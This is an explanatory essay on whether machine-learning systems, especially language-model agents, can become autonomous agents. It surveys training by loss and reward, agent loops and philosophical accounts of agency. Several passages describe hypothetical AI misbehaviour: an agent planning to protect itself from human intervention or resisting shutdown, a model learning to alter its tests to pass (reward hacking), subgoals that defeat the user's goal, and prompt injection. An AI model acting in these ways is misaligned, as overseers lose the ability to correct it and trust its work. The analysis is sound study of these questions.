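# Can machine learning systems become autonomous agents? Statistical optimisation and the argument from growing capability

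## What machine learning optimises, and what would make a system an agent

In machine learning, programmers choose a flexible mathematical formula, a measure of error or reward, and a procedure that adjusts the formula until the error falls or the reward rises. They do this instead of writing out the program's rules themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are built this way. Companies now connect these models to tools that let them run code, search the web or make purchases, and sell the combination as "AI agents".

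People disagree about whether that name fits. The optimisation view, held by some researchers and critics, is that training produces fitted predictors, or tools fitted to a reward, which can do harm as other machines can but have no goals of their own. The capability-gain view, held by others who expect large gains in capability, is that a system able to finish long, hard tasks will pursue outcomes, so calling it "only optimisation" understates the risk. Each label covers a family of positions that differ a good deal. The two sides disagree partly because people use "optimise" and "agent" in several senses, which are hard to sort out without knowing what training does.

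### Learning from error

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network with billions of them. Its input is text that software has cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its output is the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is called next-token prediction. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws the next token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

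Training starts from parameters that predict nothing useful. To improve them, engineers need a loss function, which is a rule that produces a single number for how bad the predictions are. For language models this is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the training text. The loss on a token rises as that probability falls, from 0 at a probability of 1 to 0.69 at one half and 4.6 at one in a hundred.

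Given the text "The train leaves at", a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens assigns a probability of 0.7 to "noon", 0.2 to "six" and 0.1 to "dawn". The text continues with "noon", so the loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357.

Gradient descent reduces the loss. For each adjustable quantity, it calculates the slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that quantity alone changed slightly. It then moves every quantity slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, the adjustable quantities are the logits, the raw scores that the network gives the tokens. The network converts these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. With cross-entropy, the slope for the correct token is its probability minus 1, and the slope for any other token is its probability.

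| Token | Probability before | Slope of the loss on its logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon (correct) | 0.700 | −0.300 | 0.788 |
| six | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.137 |
| dawn | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.075 |

A step of size 1 subtracts each slope from its logit, so "noon" gains 0.3 and the others lose 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of "noon" rises to about 0.79 and the loss falls to about 0.24. The slope on "noon" shrinks to −0.21, so the next step is smaller.

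In a real network the logits cannot be adjusted on their own, because they depend on the parameters. The training software therefore uses the chain rule of calculus to compute a slope for each parameter from the slopes for the logits, and it takes far smaller steps, each averaged over many texts. A change that improves predictions about train times also alters the other predictions, so parameters that capture regularities do better than parameters that suit one sentence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context and "not a table of canned completions".

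Once training ends, the loss function is no longer used and the parameters are fixed. An ordinary conversation does not change them. The training procedure minimised the loss and the chatbot is the result, so the common remark that a chatbot "just minimises a loss function" is imprecise. Whatever the chatbot does when it runs has to follow from its final parameters.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of correct answers to copy. The system produces an output, a human rater or an automatic test gives it a score, called a reward, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

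Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B, and a predictor trains on records in which A appears 90% of the time. If the predictor gives A a probability of *q*, its average loss is −0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest, at 0.325, when *q* is 0.9. Raising *q* to 0.99 would increase the loss to 0.470, because each B in the records would add a large loss. The predictor therefore learns the mixture in the records, and the loss doesn't depend on whether A was a sensible thing to do. A program that samples from the predictor's probabilities outputs A nine times in ten, while one that always picks the likeliest option outputs A every time. Lin asks readers to distinguish the distribution a model has learned from the samples that a particular program draws from it.

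Suppose a reward learner starts with the same 90% probability of choosing A and receives a reward of 0.4 for A and 1 for B. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. A's reward is below this average and B's is above it, so a gradient step on the average reward moves probability from A to B. The first step, of size 1, lowers the probability of A only from 0.90 to about 0.89, because the learner rarely tries B. Every later step also lowers it, and the average reward reaches its maximum of 1 only when the probability of A is zero, regardless of the 90% in the old records.

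The predictor's training text stays the same whatever it predicts, while the reward learner's training depends on the results of its own outputs. This is why researchers in reinforcement learning speak of an "agent" that acts in an "environment". In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) count this kind of training as a step towards agency, but add that humans still set the goals.

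Developers train most commercial language models first on next-token prediction, then on example instructions and answers, and then with reinforcement learning, where rewards come from human preferences or from properties such as correctness. The later stages change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin objects to the common picture of them as a removable filter on top of a neutral core. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are public. Some of its political censorship comes from filters on the company's servers, but some is in the parameters, and outside groups reduced the refusals by retraining or editing the model itself.

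After reinforcement learning, a model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, so "next-token predictor" accurately describes the form of its output. But these probabilities are no longer estimates of how some document would continue. They are closer to the probabilities that the model will say or do particular things, so the phrase describes at best part of what training selected for.

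### From predictions to actions

By itself a language model does nothing in the world. Text goes in and probabilities come out. The extra ingredient in an AI agent is a fairly ordinary piece of software, the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Say that a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file:

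1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a description of the available tools, some notes about permissions and the current folder, and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model and collects the tokens that the model generates. In this case they spell out a tool call, a command that prints the contents of the README file.
3. The software runs the command and adds both the command and its result to the end of the prompt.
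4. It sends the longer prompt to the same model. The likely continuation is now different, because the text of the README file is part of the input, and the new tokens may spell out a command that edits the file.
5. This repeats until the model generates a message to the user and no further tool call. The loop then stops and control goes back to the user.

Bolin mentions that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, so the software has to replace the history with a shorter version when the prompt approaches the model's maximum input length.

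In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. The loop gives the model this form, with the prompt holding the observations so far. A command is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of its next-token probabilities. If a command has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the model will issue it with a probability of 0.684. Once a program executes the model's commands, the distribution over text is also a distribution over actions, even though the network itself is unchanged.

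That is Lin's answer to people who call language models "just" next-token predictors. The description is correct for each call to the model but incomplete for the whole system. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected an older OpenAI model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, against 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without tools. The lower scores come from several models, so this is a poor before-and-after test. Lin also cites a cleaner comparison from FreshQA, a test of factual questions, where GPT-4's accuracy was 32.6% to 49.0% higher with retrieved documents than without them. Both results measure competence and are not evidence about whether the system has goals. Lin wants to keep competence and agency separate, and denies that current systems have unified beliefs or intentions.

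Franceschelli and Musolesi examine the same loop and find it less impressive. In their account, what people call an agent's reasoning is a prediction of what would come next after the prompt and some "thinking" keywords, and its choice of action is another prediction after some "acting" keywords. It is the same computation as before, run repeatedly. They accept that the model's outputs now steer events, and they use this to distinguish a workflow, where a developer has fixed the order of steps in advance, from an agent, where the model's outputs determine which tool comes next. Authors therefore agree on the mechanics but disagree about how much the word "agent" should imply.

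### Being optimised, optimising and having a goal

Arguments on this topic often switch between meanings of "optimisation". Being produced by optimisation is different from carrying out optimisation when running, and both are different from having a goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper's example of something that was optimised but is not an optimiser is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through parameter settings. An image classifier trained by gradient descent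 generally is not, however low its error. Good results alone don't show that a system is an optimiser, because it may reach a high score without searching for it. Whether training ever produces a learned optimiser, a network that runs such a search of its own, depends on what happens inside the network.

Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" for whatever objective an optimiser searches with, which is looser than ordinary usage. A route planner counts as an optimiser because it searches for the shortest route, but few people would say it wants the traveller to reach the destination. It prints the route and stops, and it does nothing if the road closes an hour later. Conversely, an animal or a machine might repeatedly reach the same outcome through well-tuned habits, with no internal search. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient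 for the coherent objectives they worry about.

So saying that a system is "only optimisation" tells us little about whether it is an agent. If the phrase means that gradient descent produced the system, it is true of every neural network, including any that might turn out to have goals. A system can also optimise without wanting anything, as the route planner shows.

### Thin and demanding senses of agency

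The most permissive definition of an agent comes from computer science. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". Any system that maps observations to actions meets this definition. A language model in an agent loop clearly qualifies, but so does a motion-sensitive light switch. The light switch example comes from *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026.

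Chai and Railton would rather not draw a line at all. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it
- having goals and directing resources at them
- attaching expected values to possible behaviours
- selecting behaviour on that basis
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions over time
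- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A sponge larva has a low level of agency. It cannot plan, but it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a similar level. Systems that recognise handwritten digits or predict the shapes of proteins are not agents, because they only predict and sort.

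Other authors do set minimum conditions for agency, and these differ enough to change which systems count as agents. Wissuchek and Zschech compare two well-known proposals. Floridi and Sanders (2004) required an artificial agent to interact with its surroundings, operate without direct control and adapt, but they did not require it to have a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) required an agent to be distinct from its environment, be able to initiate action in it and behave according to some goal or norm. An adaptive machine without a goal is therefore an agent under the first proposal but not the second. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes five stricter conditions, including a standing intent and some appraisal of what is significant. A system that falls short of these may still react, execute, respond or optimise, but it does not count as an agent under that proposal.

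The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance falls between these functional lists and the very demanding definitions. People take this stance when they predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, as they often do. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, expects it to protect its queen without thinking about its code. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, and that there is no deeper fact to find about whether it is one.

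Many readers have thought that this leaves too much to the observer. List proposes treating success with the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously treats the stance as a practical strategy with no implications for what a system is really like, so any claim about machine intentions needs independent support. These readings lead to different conclusions about whether the same coding assistant is an agent, even if everybody agrees on how well the stance predicts its behaviour.

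The test also risks being too easy to pass. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one can ascribe an objective to anything, since a bottle cap succeeds perfectly at behaving like a bottle cap. Ascribing such an objective doesn't help us predict anything new. The intentional stance is useful only if the supposed goal explains behaviour better than a description of the mechanism would.

List offers a way to check this. A mental state, or its counterpart in a machine, makes the difference to an action if the action would not have occurred without that state and would still have occurred with it in other, similar circumstances. In the README example, a different request should lead to different commands. If the request stays the same but the file is in another folder, the commands should differ in detail, but the diagram should still end up in the file. To the extent that this happens, the goal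 is a better guide to the system's behaviour than any fact about single parameters. The goal explains less if slightly rewording the prompt diverts the system from it, and List acknowledges that language models can give inconsistent answers to different prompts.

List thinks a model could be an agent even if it merely fits its outputs to a loss function. Following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, List argues that an accurate internal picture of the world may help a model predict tokens, so training that selects only for low loss could produce internal states that function as beliefs. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. List adds that a true low-level description does not make a higher-level one false. For example, a computer can run a spreadsheet while electricity flows through its chips. This seems right, but it shows only that it is permissible to describe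 a system as having goals, and we need evidence about the particular system to show that the description is correct.

The most demanding definitions require an agent to originate its own goals. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that agency involves an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. It argues that AI systems get their purposes from outside, and that even the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from its developers. Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly conclude that agents built on language models have no intrinsic motivation, respond only to external inputs and cannot refuse to generate a response.

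A requirement of this kind has to be weak enough for humans to meet. Nobody chose the appetites that evolution and upbringing gave them, and List notes that if freedom meant control over everything that shaped one's preferences, humans would not have it either. One weaker requirement is the capacity to form and revise one's final ends, which Chai and Railton attribute to humans and other natural agents. They observe that the goals of present AI systems come mostly from the people who operate them.

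### Autonomy, and who sets the task

"Autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. In philosophy it tends to suggest self-government, while engineers usually mean the ability to work after deployment with little or no human intervention. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses the engineering sense for AI agents and distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to act intentionally.

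Operational autonomy, the plainer meaning of autonomy, is the ability to carry out a task for a long time without human direction, whoever set the task. Goal origination means setting one's own ends. A driverless taxi has a lot of operational autonomy, because it must brake or swerve before any human could respond, but no goal origination, because the passenger supplies the destination. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls such a system an "agent-for", meaning that it acts for a purpose that is meaningful to somebody else.

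The hard cases are in the middle. In one of Chai and Railton's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening. Without further prompting, the agent looks up what is showing, checks the reviews, considers the user's past preferences and pays. The user sets the goal, but the agent decides nearly all the steps, and no one could say in advance exactly what they would be. Chai and Railton think this freedom to form sub-goals makes such systems useful but also creates risk. One danger they list is that an agent might plan to protect itself from human intervention because intervention would interfere with its task. An agent could form such a plan even if its only ultimate goal came from the user.

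### The question in two parts

To ask whether machine learning systems can become autonomous agents is to ask both whether what they do is agency and whether it is dangerous, and answering one question does not answer the other. The sponge larva is a simple agent that threatens nobody, while a badly designed controller for a power grid could do catastrophic harm whether or not it meets any philosopher's definition of an agent. Chai and Railton take AI agency seriously but still think that the greatest threat for now may come from how humans design, train, use and misuse these systems. According to Lin, treating models as parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse, while treating them as proto-persons draws attention towards premature debates about their rights.

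The two families of positions also rely on different senses of agency. The optimisation view holds that a machine learning system has no goals of its own, which is compatible with a coding assistant being an agent in the textbook sense. The capability-gain view holds that the danger comes from systems that steer reliably towards outcomes over long tasks, including outcomes that somebody else chose. A proof that no model ever originates a goal would therefore not refute it, but evidence that models lose track of what they are doing as tasks grow longer would weaken it much more.

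## The case that trained predictors are tools without goals of their own

People hold the optimisation view for different reasons. Some argue from what machine learning does, others from a theory of living things, a theory of moral responsibility or the experience of watching AI agents go wrong. Each argument has to be judged separately, and some have little to do with danger.

### Curve fitting and superintelligence

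Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, has described the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. In school statistics, fitting a curve means choosing the line that passes closest to a set of points. Gradient descent does much the same with a far more flexible line, defined by billions of adjustable numbers. Pearl objected mainly that a fitted curve doesn't show what causes what. A curve fitted to old records may show that drownings rise with ice cream sales, but a council can't use it to work out whether banning ice cream would prevent drownings, because the records contain no bans.

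The remark can also be applied to agents. Nobody thinks a regression line wants anything, so if a language model is a regression line with more parameters, people who worry about what it wants have confused it with a kind of machine that belongs to a different debate.

That debate owes a lot to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that outperform humans in every intellectual respect. Bostrom's machines have a final goal and pursue it with great skill. One has the goal of making a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps using resources to make sure.

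Someone who builds machine learning systems would see several faults in this picture. An objective function such as cross-entropy scores performance on one job, like sorting images or predicting a number, and is not a final goal. A reward in reinforcement learning is closer to a goal, but engineers usually write that for a particular task too. Intelligence also means little until somebody names the task, since a program that beats every human at Go may be unable to read a train timetable. It is therefore unclear what single scale would measure a machine's progress towards superintelligence. The paperclip story also neglects uncertainty. Forecasts of a complicated world get worse quickly as they reach further ahead, and more computing power does little to help. A machine that understood this would often hold back. It would be odd to call a machine superintelligent if it ignored this uncertainty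 and tore up the world to be sure of its paperclips.

The point about objective functions is right, but it shows only that the loss is not the trained system's goal. The system may have learned some other goal in training, and in an agent loop the user's request supplies one. The point about tasks suited the image classifiers of ten years ago, each of which did one job, better than it suits a model that takes its task from a sentence in the prompt. As for caution, a machine could know the limits of its forecasts and still have bad aims, just as a competent fraudster may wait until he is fairly sure he won't be caught.

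"Curve fitting" describes how engineers made a system, not what the system can do. Suppose engineers fit a curve from camera images to steering angles, using records of human driving, and connect the output to a steering wheel. The curve now drives a car, and it can hit a pedestrian even though it wants nothing. Pearl's worry about causes applies here, because a system that has only watched others drive may fail when its own mistakes lead to situations the records don't cover. An agent that acts and observes the results is in a better position, because it can try the ban and see what happens.

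### What a bacterium has and ChatGPT lacks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make a more philosophical case. They concede that if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they find it difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. Somebody who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella has made an inference that a language model can also make. But they think this standard is too low because it doesn't distinguish actions from events. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, while being blown towards it by the wind is an event, even if the person wanted to get there.

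They prefer the 2009 conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, which require an agent to be an individual, have norms of its own and be the source of its dealings with its surroundings. Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium is an individual because its metabolism produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. Its metabolism also determines what is good or bad for it, since sugar keeps the process going and some other chemicals poison it. The bacterium then swims towards what is good for it and away from what is bad. They conclude that a language model fails the conditions on individuality and norms and partly fails the one on being the source.

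A language model seems clearly to lack individuality, because engineers build it, companies keep its servers running, and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. It also isn't obvious whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the parameters that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. Adding memory is of limited help. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of *Memento*, a film about a man who cannot form new memories and steers himself with notes and photographs. Some memory add-ons, they say, are no different from a person's to-do list. Running for longer doesn't help either, since an agent that works for a month on somebody else's servers sustains itself no more than one that works for a minute.

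However, their account allows individuality above the level of metabolism. A person is also a mesh of habits, which last because the person keeps acting on them. An agent that writes notes on how it works, reads them a week later and behaves accordingly is faintly similar, since its past behaviour maintains the pattern behind its future behaviour. Anyone with access to the notes can delete them. But memory could strengthen the resemblance, which it couldn't do if the condition were strictly about metabolism.

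The condition on norms is harder to meet. A bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way dies, but ChatGPT faces no comparable consequence for a wrong answer, and the loss function that shaped it came from outside. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that language models can often identify errors in what they have written if someone asks, but never "realize" them unprompted. Tools have weakened this evidence. When a coding agent's program crashes, the error message goes into the prompt, and the agent may issue commands to fix the fault without any human pointing it out. But a thermostat also corrects deviations, and somebody else still set the coding agent's standard of success. On this definition, the agent therefore fails the condition, because no amount of memory, tools or running time turns an external standard into one that grows out of the system's own need to keep going.

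Barandiaran and Almendros use "interactional asymmetry" for the requirement that the agent, more than its surroundings, is the source of what happens between them. A hospital patient who is moved by a nurse benefits from the movement but is not acting. They picture ChatGPT as rolling downhill from the user's prompt to its answer. They accept that agent software weakens this comparison, because the output becomes part of the next input and so the model changes the slope it rolls down. Long runs weaken it further. In a job with three hundred tool calls, the user may have supplied only one input, and the rest of the prompt comes from the developers' instructions or from the system's own commands and their results. The user's request is still in the prompt at step 250, but it no longer explains why the system is reading one file rather than another.

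Errors also accumulate over long runs. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate this with a cook who designs and follows a recipe with 98% accuracy and still ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step has a 0.98 probability of going right and any mistake ruins the result, a job of 35 steps succeeds about half the time and a job of 100 steps about 13% of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are never repaired, so it is too pessimistic about an agent that tests its work. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it was too early to judge whether such systems could even operate as if they were agents, and left this as an empirical question.

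So engineering can gradually change the verdict on one condition but can barely affect the other two, which nearly require an agent to be alive. Readers who find that requirement reasonable will accept the conclusion. But it implies little about how these systems behave, and Barandiaran and Almendros don't offer it as reassurance. They criticise sceptics who suppose that most of the risk comes from people believing the hype and would fade if everyone saw language models as simple statistical processors. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a sort of library that talks. People can give it a goal in ordinary language, and it can then issue commands to itself and check, at least partially, whether the results match the goal.

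### Sampling, choosing and commitment

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) starts from moral responsibility. Holding people responsible for an action means treating it as something they can answer for. People can answer for deliberate deception, but usually not for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure. Keshet holds that responsibility requires commitment, which in turn requires both the ability to take one's actions as one's own and what philosophers call intrinsic intentionality.

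Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature of the room only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A thermometer with a wrong reading is faulty, whereas someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to them. Keshet argues that language models, like the thermometer, have only derived intentionality. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of explaining how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything.

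The title refers to the random draw of each token, which may look like freedom because it can make the same prompt lead to different answers. Keshet replies that randomness brings unpredictability but no authorship. This is surely right, and List, who is far more open to free will in machines, also says that unpredictability is the wrong thing to look for. But a defender of machine agency can concede the point without weakening their case, because a program can remove the draw by always taking the most likely token. If anything in the system deserves to be called a choice, it is the computation that gave one command a probability of 0.99 and another 0.001.

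Keshet denies that this computation is deliberation, even in reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. Such a model may produce several candidate explanations and keep the most frequent one, but he says it doesn't recognise any of them as a reason. He writes that models learn to predict the next token of human text and that sampling comes in only afterwards. This description omits reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own samples, so the statistics of human language are not the only thing that shapes it. Keshet could answer that a score from an automatic test doesn't make words mean anything to the machine any more than text does.

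Keshet's reply to functionalists is less convincing. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right organisation has that state, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, because their claim concerns what happens between input and output. A table with a stored reply to every possible question would match a person's answers without having anything like the person's internal organisation, so a functionalist can deny that the table has beliefs. Keshet is left with the claim that no functional organisation is enough without "intrinsic significance", which functionalists dispute.

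Keshet also answers compatibilists, who think free will can exist in a deterministic world provided that actions respond to reasons. He accepts this standard but says models fail it. He argues that a model may assert that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no way to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Researchers can at least partly test responsiveness to reasons, unlike intrinsic intentionality. They could give a system a good reason and a bad reason to change its plan, and see whether it tells them apart, even when the wording changes. The results might well differ between models with the same architecture, so Keshet cannot infer them from the architecture alone.

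### Borrowed goals

A coding agent prints a README file because it is going to add a diagram, and it adds the diagram because a user asked for one. Any chain of subgoals like this seems to lead back to a person. On this argument, the machine's goals come from people, and a subgoal means nothing without the human goal it serves. Without the user's purpose, printing the file would have no point and would only be a program executing a string of tokens.

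According to Barandiaran and Almendros, written words have derived intentionality because people use them to mean things. A language model trained on those words has second-order derived intentionality. They describe a third order when the model's own "reasoning" text shapes its later outputs.

The premise is plausible as a claim about meaning but false as a claim about what will happen. A heat-seeking missile has no purpose apart from that of whoever fired it. If that person regrets firing it, the missile no longer serves anybody's purpose, but it still follows its target's engine. In an agent loop, the words "get access to the database" have their effect because they are in the prompt, so the system will keep issuing commands until something stops the loop, even if the user has lost interest or gone home.

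A subgoal can also defeat the human goal it came from. If a manager asks an agent to reduce the number of customer complaints, the agent might take down the complaints form. The manager supplied the goal, but it would be strange to say that the agent borrowed this subgoal from the manager. Training could produce tendencies that are even harder to trace to anyone. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to alter the tests. Training caused this tendency, but it serves no one's purpose, since the developers and the users both want working code.

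None of this amounts to a machine originating its own goals. Still, the borrowed-goals argument tends to imply that a machine's aims stay tied to ours, and nothing in the argument establishes that. The premise needs further support, such as evidence that agents check back when a subgoal stops serving the request.

### Agents that are hard to pin down

The arguments so far ask whether a system's goals are its own. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, ask whether there is a stable system there at all. Before saying that an agent pursues a goal, an observer has to be able to tell the agent apart from its environment, follow it through a session and recognise it in the next one. Its descriptions and actions also have to be reasonably consistent. They think language models have four features that get in the way:

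- The model keeps no record from one call to the next.
- Its outputs are partly random.
- Small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour.
- Everything reaches the model as text, including facts about its surroundings, so ambiguous or hostile phrasing can change what it takes the situation to be.

In their view, memory does not fix this, because it only adds text to the prompt without changing the model. Two agents can share one model but have separate memories, or one agent can switch memories halfway through, which makes it hard to say how many agents there are. Tools leave a useful record of what the system did, but the same model decides which tools to call, and an outsider can redirect it by hiding an instruction in the material it reads (prompt injection). Plans are fragile too, since a contradiction in the text may undo everything after it. Goldstein, a professor at the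 University of Hong Kong, makes a milder version of the point in HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*. He says that AI lacks some features of belief, including coherence and the ability to change its opinion after deployment, but that this may be changing as models get more memory.

Some of these features don't rule out a steady aim. A chess program can work out each move from the position alone, without remembering its earlier plans, and still play towards checkmate over forty moves, because the board holds the state of the game. A folder of half-finished code can likewise hold the state of a coding agent's work. A little randomness is also compatible with a steady aim, since a chess program that picks at random among equally strong moves will still beat most people.

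Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because it can change what the agent aims at. The best part of Perrier and Bennett's case is their reply to the objection that people and corporations vary too. They answer that a person stays the same person however others describe them, and that the law holds a corporation together, whereas rewriting the description in a prompt can change a language model agent's basic properties.

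They admit that how much this matters is largely an empirical question and that future models may have some built-in state. But they suspect that a more stable system is necessarily less versatile. That is a conjecture, and good employees are an obvious counterexample outside computing, since they can be steady about the assignment while staying flexible about how to do it.

### The computer made of goats

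Researchers' choice of words may also make systems look like agents when they are not. *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (de Wynter, 2026) illustrates this with a neural network built out of goats in *Age of Empires II*, an old strategy game with a map editor. Adrian de Wynter, who works at Microsoft, used the editor to construct logic gates, the simple switches that underlie all digital computing (IBM, 2026). A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. In the language that AI researchers use for their systems, the goats cooperate, share information and look "agentic".

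De Wynter reviewed hundreds of computer science papers over two years, and by IBM's account 57% of them assumed before any experiment that language models have human-like traits. Of the papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that they exist. The sample includes only papers that happened to reach one reviewer, and the high rate of positive findings could mean that the traits are real. But it's hard to test whether a trait exists after assuming that it does.

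He does not claim that models lack these traits. In his abstract, which Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* reprints, he takes no position on that question and says only that the conclusions could be wrong. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he distinguishes observable behaviour, such as a model producing an explanation of its own states, from the further claim that the model understands those states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the temptation to conflate the two "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in random objects.

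The goat example proves less than it appears to, because its absurdity may come from its small scale. A few neurons exchanging signals don't look like an agent either. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needed about 350 trillion operations to summarise a 1,750-token essay in 250 tokens. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, for 40 hours a week, would take about 500 million years. They doubt that intuitions formed at human scale are reliable at this scale. Being too wary of anthropomorphism can also be a mistake. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a complaint that researchers studying animal behaviour rejected many interesting phenomena because they feared anthropomorphism. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this attitude "anthropodenial".

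### A job and a species

All of these arguments get some of their appeal from the idea that a language model only predicts the next token. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that this idea confuses the process that shaped a system with the system itself.

Alexander's main comparison is with people. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution supplied ways of learning instead. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most important way the brain learns is by constantly predicting what its senses will report next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Alexander thinks children learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet somebody doing sums is not thinking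 about predictions or reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction.

He also cites research by Anthropic on how its language model, Claude, predicts where a line of text will break, a simple case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network uses positions along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space to represent quantities such as the number of characters so far, and compares these quantities by rotating the curves. Training that selected only for accurate predictions had produced a mechanism for counting. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes a related point about medical records. A doctor who writes that a patient "spikes a fever" is only recording what happened, but a system that has to predict those words accurately in many cases needs something like a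 theory of the disease.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training task that a model cannot represent the world or work through a problem. The comparison with the brain is weaker than the rest. Alexander calls it close but not exact, and it relies on predictive coding, a theory of the brain that not everyone accepts. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes how people come to see themselves as language models, and readers who already do may find the comparison more persuasive than they should.

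Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't show that models have goals. A picture of the world is knowledge, and the device that counts characters has no desires. Evolution selected animals for their behaviour, which gave them hunger and fear. Next-token training applies no such pressure. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, is the closer analogue. If training gives models anything like drives, reinforcement learning is the likelier source, but Alexander's essay is mostly about next-token training.

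### Which of these arguments would lower the risk

Even if every argument above is sound, most of them should make little difference to the precautions a bank takes before giving an AI agent access to its payment system. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. The bank's lawyers need to know this, but it does not make a wrong payment less likely. De Wynter's warning should make the bank suspicious of a brochure which promises that the agent "understands" its policies. This may help the bank judge the risk, but it does not reduce it. Noema's *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* (2026) draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who compared the search for a mind behind behaviour to a search for team spirit as something separate from the players. The bank's losses would come from the agent's behaviour whether or not Ryle was right about minds.

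The conditions on individuality and norms are also mostly about the word "agent", except that a system with nothing at stake in its own survival would have no reason of its own to resist being switched off. That would remove one source of danger, but the system might still resist because staying on may be useful for whatever task somebody gave it.

Subgoals do not always lapse as soon as the human purpose behind them does. If they did, the borrowed-goals argument would help a great deal, because cancelling a request would always be enough to stop the system. The curve-fitting argument would help if fitted systems broke down whenever they met something unlike their training data, because such an agent could not get far with a plan in unfamiliar conditions. Experiments can settle whether fitted systems do break down in this way.

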